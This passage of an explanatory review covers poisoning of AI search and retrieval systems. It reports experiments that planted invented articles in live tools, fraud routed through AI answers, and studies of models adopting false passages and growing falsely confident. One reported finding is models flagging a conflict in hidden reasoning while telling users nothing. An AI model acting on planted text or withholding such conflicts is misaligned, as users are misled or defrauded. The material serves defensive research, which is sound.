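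A gentler option is to have a language model inspect each snippet before the agent uses it. The researchers calculated that this would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls if only user-written pages were checked, and 33% to 61% if every page were. They don't report a detection rate.

Statistical filters that need less compute failed to reliably separate planted snippets from ordinary ones. Three measures of text predictability, including perplexity, had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The planted snippets were also more fluent, so a filter that removes odd-looking text would remove genuine comments first.

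The last defence was to check the finished report for signs of manipulation. On a scale where 1 means identical, poisoned reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 for similarity to clean reports on the same question. Clean reports on different questions within a topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80 against each other. One planted sentence seems to leave the rest of a report mostly unchanged. But the comparison favours the attacker, because reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have given a fairer baseline. In practice, an operator has no clean report to compare with.

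Site moderators are not much better placed. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang points out that real users recommend restaurants too, so a moderator can hardly ban a comment just because it might mislead a language model. Reddit told the outlet that it has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious, seemingly automated accounts to prove a human runs them.

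### Experiments on live search tools

Other people have published false material to see what would happen. The most thorough attempt is by Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* covers ten AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and the Chinese services Doubao and DeepSeek. The researchers first recorded which websites the tools cite, then tried to publish on 22 platforms connected with those sites. On 15 of them, a new account could register and post with little or moderate difficulty.

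In April 2026 the researchers published 27 articles on nine platforms that the AI tools often cite. A third of the articles described the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented engineering method with an invented institute behind it. Another third promoted a keyboard that doesn't exist. The rest argued over whether AI will replace junior programmers, an already widely covered subject, and cited a made-up statistic. Each article contained distinctive names and numbers so the researchers could recognise them in later answers.

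| Topic | Tools that cited an article within a week | Later answers that cited one | Later answers that repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The last two columns cover only tools that had cited an article, starting from the day each first did so. Across all ten tools and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated one of its details. Perplexity cited the concept articles in 37% of its later answers but never repeated an invented detail.

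Liu and colleagues then tried ten more invented topics, with three posts each. Nine succeeded, each on three to eight tools. The tenth, a scented storage box, failed, and the tools apparently misread or rewrote its name. DeepSeek cited none of the planted material in either experiment.

The platform the researchers posted on made a large difference. In all five comparisons on obscure travel destinations, the article on a frequently cited platform surfaced first. In the most extreme case, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site received no citations in a week. The researchers took everything down after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the concept articles on day 15.

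They also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a fictitious imaging technique. Within half an hour, the firm had put up 13 posts on five Chinese platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't give a success rate.

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a ranking of the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists on his own website, placing himself first and citing a championship that doesn't exist. According to the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google Search were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. But when Gizmodo asked afterwards, Google answered that no prominent technology journalists are known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT seemed to have dropped the claim as well.

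The claims that spread best in these experiments were about subjects no one else had covered. Nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol or ranked reporters by hot dog eating, so the search had nothing true to return. Laboratory attacks try to replace well-documented facts, but neither Germain nor the Fudan group tried this. The question about junior programmers came closest, because the planted articles had to compete with ordinary coverage, and their invented details hardly ever reached the answers. It would probably be much harder to get a live search tool to say that Manchester United's home ground is Wembley than to get it to praise an unknown restaurant.

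### Promotion, fraud and unexplained errors

Outside research, marketing seems to be the most common motive. Liu and colleagues found 13 firms that sell visibility in AI answers, some claiming hundreds of clients. After a draft of the Cornell study became public, several online communities reported that they had been targets too, and they changed their moderation. 404 Media describes a suspected case from a Reddit forum on biohacking. A user posted screenshots from a tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol, waited for replies, then edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator suspected the app's makers and deleted the thread. No one has established who wrote the post or whether it affected an AI tool.

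Criminal use has also been reported, though so far mainly as allegations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, describes an Oregon man who, according to the FBI, used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. The victims had already heard the lie from the man himself, so a search that appeared to confirm it would have been persuasive.

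Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that, in a scheme known as Dark Sourcery, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search directed consumers to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks, including one that imitated Lufthansa's. This resembles the laboratory attack more than restaurant recommendations do, because a question about an airline's support number has a right answer and the tools gave a wrong one. Callers who trust the number may give their card details to a fraudster.

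Fake shops also appear in AI answers. In June, TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) passed on a warning about them from Ask Silver, a scam-checking service. In November, Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026) reported a test by the company Podqi that used questions about some 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. The sites included impersonators of real retailers and sellers of knock-offs. These percentages don't measure poisoning, because the sites' owners may have built them to catch ordinary shoppers without considering language models.

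The same caution applies to wrong AI answers, because a false answer alone does not show what caused it. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* concerns a serious error that a planted page could produce, but so could a joke that the system treated as fact or a true article that the model garbled.

Nobody knows how often people receive answers that someone has deliberately poisoned. The experiments measure what happens after someone plants a text, and the criminal cases are known because victims or researchers noticed them. Estimating the rate would require a representative sample of real questions and a way to tell which cited pages someone had planted. The companies keep the questions private, and as Liu and colleagues note, an answer shows a page's address but not who paid for the page or why.

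## Why a model adopts a false passage over what it already knows

A model may have already learned the answer to the stadium question, unlike the answer to a question about an invented restaurant. If it can name Old Trafford without retrieval but a passage says Wembley, it has to choose between the two answers. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Models often ignored the passage in the first experiments on such conflicts but mostly followed it in later ones, partly because the models had changed and partly because the false passages were better written.

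### Swapping names in a true passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made conflicts by find-and-replace. They took a passage that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name, usually of the same type. For a question about whom the US fought in the First World War, the altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and measured how often it held on to the old answer:

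$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies that give the original answer and *p*ₛ the share that give the substitute. Longpre and colleagues call this the memorization ratio.

The study mainly tested T5, a text generator from Google, after training it to answer from retrieved passages. T5 rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. A version trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Many of the other replies matched neither answer. Larger models were more likely to keep the original answer. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

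In 2021 the worry was that models relied too little on the passages they retrieved. Longpre and colleagues treated this as a fault to correct, since a model that repeats memorised answers can't keep up with changing facts.

### Passages written to support the false answer

Swapping one name for another in a passage often makes it incoherent. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. The researchers suspected that models ignored such passages because the passages were incoherent, so they had ChatGPT write new ones from scratch.

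The researchers first asked each of eight models a question without retrieval and had it write background information supporting its answer. Then they chose a different answer and had ChatGPT invent a passage supporting it. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the government's website and mentions the royal palace there. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, because its original answer can't have been firm.

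The models that mostly kept their answers against swapped names gave them up against the written passages. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9% of the time when they saw only two contradicting passages. With one passage supporting each answer, these figures rose to 43% and 65%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and it was strongest for well-known subjects.

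The 3.7% overstates how easily ChatGPT gave up true beliefs, because the models had instructions to answer from the evidence and ChatGPT's remembered answers on PopQA were wrong about as often as they were right. Switching was right in one case, for example, where the remembered answer named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal* and the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

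### Implausible values and prior confidence

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, separated cases where the model was right from cases where the passage was right. They generated 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a text that contained the answer. They then changed the answer in the text by fixed steps, for instance from a tenth of the true number to ten times that number.

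When the model's closed-book answer was right and the text was wrong, GPT-4o gave the text's answer 61% of the time, and Claude Opus 31%. (The paper also reports a "context bias" of half this size for every model, apparently because it divides the same cases by a larger total.)

Across the question sets, models adopted the text's answer less often the further it was from their own. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg when given no text, although the reference answer is 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when an altered text gave that dose, but kept to 20 mg when the text gave 300 mg. Wu and colleagues set the false values themselves, so this is experimental evidence that models are somewhat protected against implausible values. That protection is little help against an attacker, who can choose a plausible false answer.

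The models also followed the text less when they had been confident without it. For every 10-point increase in the token probability of the closed-book answer, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the kind of question. Even at the steepest rate, going from 50% to 100% confidence would lower adoption by only 22.5 points. This result is a correlation, because nobody changed the model's confidence while keeping the question the same. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) fits it into a more general account, treating a passage as something that shifts the model's initial answer probabilities, which have a measurable weight in the result.

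### The same conflicts on newer models

For *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write a false news-style passage for each of 3,629 questions about dated events. About half of the events happened before the models' training data ended and half afterwards. In one prompt, they warned the model that the passage might be incorrect and told it to give whichever answer it believed. In the other, they told it to check whether the passage was trustworthy, use it as the primary basis for the answer, and abstain if it was unreliable. The table shows how often the models gave the planted answer.

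| Model | Earlier events, "answer you believe" | Earlier events, "verify the passage" | Later events, "answer you believe" | Later events, "verify the passage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 75% | 92% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 34% | 87% | 81% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 82% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 87% | 89% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 72% | 61% |

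Under the more permissive prompt, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini resisted false passages about earlier events much better than the other models. A prompt that asked for verification made them adopt more false answers, mostly on questions they could answer correctly without a passage. On those questions, adoption rose by 37 points for GPT-5.1 and 60 points for o4-mini. For example, o4-mini correctly named Joe Biden's December 2020 nominee to run the US health department when it had no passage, and again when it had a false passage under the permissive prompt. Under the verification prompt, it gave the false passage's answer, Julian Castro.

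The same prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy when the passage was true, from 92% to 63% on earlier events, almost entirely because the model abstained. Checking a passage for relevance and internal consistency does little to catch a well-written falsehood, and it can still lead the model to reject a sound passage.

Gemini wrote the passages and judged the answers, with no human review, though GPT-5.1's labels matched 92% of Gemini's in a sample. Each prompt contained only one passage, so the results don't show how adding a true passage would have changed the outcome.

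Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on exam-level knowledge. They selected 86 questions on health, economics and psychology that every model got right at least 80% of the time, and generated documents arguing for a wrong option. The models mostly chose the document's answer, but they mostly resisted the passages in an older test, FaithEval, which contradict common sense. This suggests that testing models with obvious falsehoods makes them look safer than they are.

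Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict, and usually the model adopted the document's answer without comment. Sometimes the model pointed out the problem and adopted the answer anyway, most visibly with Gemini and Qwen. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek also noted the conflict more often in their reasoning, which the user may never see, than in the explanation they gave the user. When Luo and colleagues tested realistic tasks such as drafting a leaflet, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

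### What makes a passage convincing

In most systems a planted passage competes with others. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied this using contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web paragraphs arguing each side. They gave a model one paragraph for each answer, in both orders, and told it to use only those. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

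Paragraphs whose embeddings were closer to the question's won more often with every model except GPT-4. The researchers then edited the paragraphs to test whether relevance was the cause. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective tended to have no effect or lower the win rate. Adding one opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. This suggests that the part of a PoisonedRAG passage that matches the question may also make the model more likely to adopt the passage's answer.

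Asking the models directly would not have revealed this. When Wan and colleagues had them rate how convincing a paragraph was, the ratings bore little relation to which paragraphs' answers the models adopted.

The study did not include web addresses or publication dates with the paragraphs, so it tested the effect of a credible style rather than a credible source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of sources by giving 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, building or company that differed on one detail. They then measured how much the answer probabilities changed when each table had a named source. These sources were also fictional and ranged from plausible newspapers to random usernames.

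All the models favoured a table with a source over one without. Overall they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and they favoured newspapers with a larger circulation. Because the subjects were fictional, the models had no prior knowledge that could conflict with the tables. But the AuthChain paper's earlier experiment with invented endorsements found a large effect on familiar facts too.

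Models use information about who wrote a text, but they have no reliable way to check it. A source's name reaches the model as text in the prompt, and if the name appears inside a poisoned passage, the attacker wrote it. *From Evidence to Belief* reports experiments from 2025 showing that a model's confidence can fail to reflect how unreliable the evidence is. In the experiments on source labels, researchers changed the labels and the answers changed, so labels do affect answers. But none of those experiments gave a model a label it could verify, so the claim that models adopt false passages because they lack verifiable labels is still an inference.

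The order of the passages affects some models, but not all in the same direction. Given one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, Llama 2 7B kept that answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second. PaLM 2 also kept its answer more often when the supporting passage came second, ChatGPT did so slightly more often when it came first, and order made little difference to GPT-4. An attacker who doesn't know which model is in use therefore can't know which position is best for the poisoned passage.

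A false claim gains a more dependable advantage when more of the retrieved passages support it. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 91% of the time when two passages supported that answer and one contradicted it, but only 50% of the time when one supported it and two contradicted it. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could overturn a model's preference for the more credible one. When Wu and colleagues added four similar but unaltered documents to the false one, GPT-4o adopted the false claim 38% of the time, down from 58%.

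### Prompts and training that favour the passage

The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model follows a passage over what it already knows. Wu and colleagues found that the model followed the text less when told to use reasonable judgement than when told to adhere strictly to the text, especially where it had been confident in its own answer.

Lai and Huang tried to separate the effects of telling a model to check a passage and telling it to prefer the passage. On 902 questions about recent events, telling o4-mini to prefer the passage raised adoption of the false answer from 82% to 97%. Adding an instruction to check the passage lowered adoption only to 96%. The instruction to prefer the passage seems to have caused the increase, although the prompts also differed in other wording.

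The opposite instruction worked well for earlier events. This prompt warned that the passage could be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge if the two conflicted. With it, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost to false passages under the verification prompt. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point in all five models tested.

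Training can have a similar effect without any instruction. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to T5's training data and trained it to give the swapped answer. On test questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorization ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered questions from outside the training set rose by 4 to 7 points, so the change looked like a clear improvement. T5 also followed passages more readily if its training passages had come from a better retriever, presumably because it had learned that the answer was usually in the passage.

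Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, found the same effect in newer models. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions with eight documents in each prompt, and varied how many of the eight (none, four or all) came from the question's subject. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, and worse when the documents were misleading or absent.

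They explain this as a saving. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the error at or below *ρ* when the model can read a context of length *k*. Then for any longer context *m*,

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho),$$

because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra text. A model that can look things up needs to store less, and has less to fall back on when the text is false. The inequality only proves that storing less is possible. The fine-tuning results are the evidence that it happens.

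Other kinds of training can make a model rely less on supplied text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three common instruction-tuning datasets depend on such text, and its experiments support the view that models trained on these datasets learn to give it less weight. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on answers it already knew made it rely more on memory. The 2025 paper trains on false contexts to reverse this tendency.

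Training data can clearly cause a model to follow or neglect passages. But the T5 and Qwen3 models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and the makers of GPT-5.1 and similar products don't publish their training data, so it is unknown how much of those products' behaviour comes from such training.

### Copying and recall inside the model

Language models have separate means of copying a word from the prompt and recalling one from their weights. In the stadium example, copying favours "Wembley" and recall favours "Old Trafford". Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the point where the model is writing. Feed-forward layers, which researchers often link to stored facts, then transform that information. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) studies the problem in a two-layer toy model trained both to recall facts, such as the capital of China,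 and to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

Several groups have searched full-sized models for the parts that make them adopt a passage. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes work by Jin and colleagues that distinguished "context heads" from "memory heads". The paper also found attention heads that process the context even when nothing in the prompt conflicts with the model's knowledge. This suggests that models tend to copy from context in general, even without first assessing whether the passage is credible.

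The better evidence comes from changing those parts and observing the effect on the model's answers. *To Copy or Not to Copy* recounts that Jin and colleagues made a model rely more on the prompt or more on memory by removing selected attention heads. The 2026 review of that work also covers an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to choose between the two and found a single direction in one layer that could be adjusted to control how much the models relied on each. Uzunoglu and colleagues connect this behaviour to training. They found that informative documents shifted training updates from feed-forward layers towards attention, and their interventions showed that this shift increased reliance on the prompt.

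Switching off the context heads may not solve the problem. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises results from Li and colleagues, who found that a head can change from one role to the other when the conflict changes slightly. The paper also reports that the combined effect of several interventions isn't simply the sum of their separate effects. The experiments show that these components affect whether a model copies or recalls, but they don't identify a fixed part that makes it accept false passages.

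### Why following the passage is often right

A model that ignored every passage contradicting what it already knew would be safe from poisoning but would gain almost nothing from retrieval. GPT-4o answered 47% of the ClashEval questions correctly without a passage and 94% with a correct one. On news questions, its accuracy rose from 9% to 97%. When its own answer was wrong and the passage was right, GPT-4o followed the passage 90% of the time and kept its own answer 4% of the time. The same tendency to follow passages also led it to adopt false values.

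For later events in FutureBench, the models got at most 10% of answers right without a passage. GPT-5.1 reached 87% with a true passage and gave the planted answer 92% of the time with a false one. It had almost no knowledge of these events to check either passage against, so warnings could do little. On earlier events, one warning prompt restored nearly all the correct answers lost to false passages. On later events, the same prompt lowered o4-mini's adoption of planted answers only from 82% to 75%, and reduced accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

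Lai and Huang's good result on earlier events may not carry over to questions whose answers change, which people often ask a search tool. Their questions were about dated events, such as whom Biden nominated in December 2020, so the answers are fixed. The model that Lewis and colleagues tested on changing political offices kept up because it followed the documents. A model told to trust its own knowledge in any conflict might keep naming the former office-holders. If Manchester United did move to another stadium, the first true passage about the move would contradict what the model learned in training, just as the planted Wembley passage does.

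## Why confidence rises with retrieved text, true or false

Retrieved text can raise a model's confidence in an answer whether or not the text is true. For example, a passage that names Wembley as Manchester United's stadium can lead the model to give that wrong answer with more confidence. The answer's tokens become more probable when the model can copy them from the prompt, and repeated samples agree more when they all copy the same name. A model that states its confidence as a number can also give a higher number because it treats the passage as support.

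The extra confidence is usually justified, because a model that lacked an answer should be more confident once it retrieves one from an encyclopedia. In *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in RAG systems, retrieval methods with higher accuracy tended to have lower uncertainty (correlation −0.76). A planted passage can lower uncertainty in the same way while making the answer wrong.

### Seven uncertainty measures, with and without a passage

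Soudani and colleagues tested how retrieved text affects uncertainty in two models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used about 3,000 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA (trivia questions from the web) and PopQA. For each question, they sampled ten answers from each model without a passage and ten with one. Three ordinary retrievers supplied passages. The researchers also added two artificial conditions, one in which the passage always contained the correct answer and one in which it was chosen at random from the corpus.

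They compared seven uncertainty measures. The simplest is predictive entropy,

$$\mathrm{PE} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ln P(r_b \mid x),$$

where *B* is the number of sampled answers, here ten, and *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the answer *r* after reading the prompt *x*. If every sampled answer has a probability of 0.88, the predictive entropy is 0.13. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning first. A weighting scheme called MARS gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning, and applying it to both entropies makes four measures.

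The other three measures use only the text of the answers. A separate model scores the similarity of every pair, and each measure summarises those scores differently. Degree is one minus the average similarity. Eccentricity measures how far the answers lie from their common centre. The eigenvalue score approximates the number of different meanings among the answers. Five answers of "Old Trafford" and five of "Wembley" would give a degree of 0.5 and an eigenvalue score of 2. Ten answers of "Wembley" would give a degree of 0 and an eigenvalue score of 1.

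These are the averages for PopQA. The scales differ, so the numbers are only comparable along a row.

| Measure | Llama 2: no passage | Llama 2: random passage | Llama 2: correct passage | Mistral: no passage | Mistral: random passage | Mistral: correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.19 | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.26 |
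| Predictive entropy with MARS | 1.59 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 2.35 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy with MARS | 5.38 | 4.71 | 3.27 | 6.47 | 4.05 | 3.45 |
| Degree | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Eccentricity | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Eigenvalue score | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

By the formula above, Llama 2's predictive entropies correspond to a typical answer probability of 28% with no passage, 33% with a random passage and 71% with the correct one. With the ordinary retrievers, its predictive entropy was between 0.35 and 0.54. Mistral's ten answers had about four meanings with no passage and about one with either a random passage or the correct one. Soudani and colleagues conclude that these measures give lower uncertainty whenever the prompt contains retrieved text, without properly accounting for its relevance.

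Retrieved text doesn't always raise confidence. On TriviaQA, a random passage raised Llama 2's predictive entropy from 1.14 to 1.42 and Mistral's from 0.96 to 1.08, meaning both models became less certain. The prompts with a passage also limited answers to ten tokens, while those without one set no limit. Shorter answers tend to have higher probabilities and vary less, so the limit may explain part of the drop in entropy seen with other passages. It can't explain the difference between random and correct passages, because their prompts were otherwise the same.

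The averages also combine answers that changed with answers that stayed the same. When Llama 2 gave the same PopQA answer with and without a random passage, its eigenvalue score hardly changed, from 2.27 to 2.22, so most of the overall drop must come from questions where the answer changed. Some of the new answers may have been confident wrong names, but others may have been replies saying that the document didn't help, and ten similarly worded replies of that kind would also count as agreement.

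Other studies suggest that models often detect when passages are useless. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that confidence became more spread out when none of the passages helped. With one helpful passage among ten, the models were well calibrated overall and tended to be underconfident on most kinds of question. In *I Don't Know* (2026), when the passages were irrelevant, systems that could decline to answer did so in 114 of 120 runs with a GPT model and in all 120 with a Mistral model.

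The evidence is stronger for passages that appear to answer the question, as a planted passage does, but the effect still varies. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 17B and Qwen3 80B on questions they answered correctly both with and without a relevant passage. The passage clearly affected the likelihood of the answer on TriviaQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions. On PopQA the test detected an effect only for Llama 4, and on Natural Questions it detected none for any of the models.

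### How uncertainty should respond to a true passage

Soudani and colleagues also set out five axioms for how uncertainty should change after the model reads a passage. The table illustrates each one with the stadium question. The last column gives Llama 2's average eigenvalue score on PopQA for questions of each type, first without a passage and then with one.

| Answer without the passage | Answer with the passage | Answer the passage supports | Uncertainty should | Measured change |
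|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | fall | 2.03 → 1.14 |
| Wembley | Wembley | Old Trafford | rise | 2.09 → 1.27 |
| Wembley | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | fall | 4.73 → 1.11 |
| Old Trafford | Wembley | Old Trafford | rise | 2.56 → 1.41 |
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | neither (irrelevant passage) | stay about the same | 2.27 → 2.22 |

Both rules for changed answers follow from the premise that wrong answers should have higher uncertainty than right ones. If the passage is true and the model switches to the answer it supports, the new answer is right and the old one was wrong, so uncertainty should fall. If the model switches away from the supported answer, uncertainty should rise. The rules for unchanged answers are based on intuition. A passage that agrees with the model's answer should lower uncertainty, one that disagrees should raise it somewhat, and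 an irrelevant one should leave it unchanged.

On PopQA, average uncertainty fell in both cases where it should have risen. The eigenvalue score rose for only 21% of the questions on which Llama 2 lost a correct answer, and for 7% of those on which it kept a wrong one. The researchers sorted questions into the five cases by comparing the model's answers with the known correct ones. They got broadly similar results when they sorted the questions with a classifier that checks whether a passage contradicts an answer.

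The failures were less consistent on the other question sets. On TriviaQA, Llama 2's predictive entropy rose from 0.89 to 1.36 on average when a wrong answer replaced a correct one, as the rule requires, but it hardly changed on Natural Questions. None of the seven measures satisfied all five rules, though some gave a partial warning on some kinds of question.

### Why the rules fail with a false passage

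The rules assume that the passage is true, but a planted passage is false. Suppose the model first answers Old Trafford, which is correct, and the planted passage gives Wembley. If the model switches to Wembley, the passage supports its new answer, so the rules require uncertainty to fall. If it keeps Old Trafford, the passage contradicts its answer, so the rules require uncertainty to rise. A measure that followed every rule would therefore rate the false answer as more reliable and the correct answer as less reliable.

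Soudani and colleagues also assume that the retrieved text doesn't contradict itself on the question. A prompt with one planted passage and four true ones can violate this assumption too, and the rules don't cover that case.

They didn't test false passages, so their measurements don't show directly how poisoning affects confidence. In their data, uncertainty fell most when the model gave up its own answer for the one in the passage. A successful attack also makes the model switch to the passage's answer, so uncertainty would probably fall then too. The drop might be smaller, however, because their models were very unsure of the wrong answers they started with, while a model that already knows the answer starts with less uncertainty.

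Sampling more answers doesn't solve the problem, because every sample comes from the same prompt. If the model always copies the passage, a hundred samples will agree as closely as ten.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats retrieval as both reducing and adding uncertainty. A passage can supply knowledge the model lacks, but it can also be irrelevant, incomplete or in conflict with other evidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025) try to measure both effects in systems that retrieve and reason over several steps. Their method alters individual steps and checks whether the answer changes, so it can capture variation from retrieval as well as from the model's sampling.

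### A correction that relies on the passage

Soudani and colleagues used their rules to correct existing uncertainty scores. Let *r*₁ be the answer without the passage and *r*₂ the answer with it. The corrected uncertainty is

$$U_{\mathrm{cal}} = (k_4 - \alpha)\,U, \qquad \alpha = k_1 E(r_1,r_2) + k_2 R(c,q,r_1) + k_3 R(c,q,r_2).$$

*E* is close to 1 if the two answers mean the same thing. *R* is close to 1 if the passage *c* supports the given answer to question *q*. The four constants came from a search over 300 validation questions per dataset, which aimed to satisfy the axioms and maximise AUROC. With either of two standard support checkers, the best values were *k*₁ = 0.05, *k*₂ = 0.05, *k*₃ = 0.90 and *k*₄ = 1.20.

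On ordinary questions, the correction improved the AUROC of all four measures tested with Llama 2 on all three datasets when it used a support checker called MiniCheck. For the eigenvalue score, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.72 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.78 on TriviaQA. Nearly all the weight is on *k*₃, the coefficient on the passage's support for the final answer, so the correction in effect adds a groundedness check to the uncertainty score.

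The formula also shows what would happen with a planted passage. The paper does not report the multipliers below, but they follow from the published constants if the passage supports Wembley and the checkers are ideal, returning exactly 0 or 1.

| Answer without the passage | Answer with the passage | α | Multiplier for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Wembley | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | 0.05 | 1.15 |
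| Wembley | Wembley | 1.00 | 0.20 |

When the model switches to the false answer, the two answers differ and the passage doesn't support the first one, so only the *k*₃ term remains. α is then 0.90, so the correction multiplies uncertainty by 1.20 − 0.90 = 0.30. When the model keeps the correct answer, only the *k*₁ term remains, and uncertainty is multiplied by 1.15. For the corrected score to rank the false answer as less reliable, its uncorrected uncertainty would have to be almost four times that of the correct answer.

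An experiment with a different support checker shows that the ranking can reverse in practice. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) poisoned a system that answers questions about UK building regulations and used a small classifier to compare each sentence of an answer with the evidence it cited. When a filter kept out text from unapproved documents, the classifier's confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.58). Without the filter, the AUROC was 0.21, so wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. The thesis attributes this to the planted text, which supported the wrong answers.

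### When one author writes all the evidence

PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question that make the same claim in different words. A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how this repetition can make a reader very confident if the reader treats each passage as independent evidence.

Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of Old Trafford, a probability of 90%. Suppose also that a passage naming Wembley is four times as likely to exist if Wembley is the right answer as if Old Trafford is. After *n* independent passages, the odds are

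$$\frac{P(\text{Wembley})}{P(\text{Old Trafford})} = \frac{1}{9}\times 4^{n}.$$

One passage changes the odds of Wembley against Old Trafford to 4 to 9, which leaves Old Trafford at 69%. Five passages change them to 1,024 to 9, which puts Wembley at 99%. The table also shows ten sampled answers in about these proportions, and the entropy over the two groups.

| Wembley passages | Probability of Wembley | Ten samples (Old Trafford / Wembley) | Entropy |
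|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9 / 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 31% | 7 / 3 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 64% | 4 / 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 88% | 1 / 9 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 97% | 0 / 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0 / 10 | 0 |

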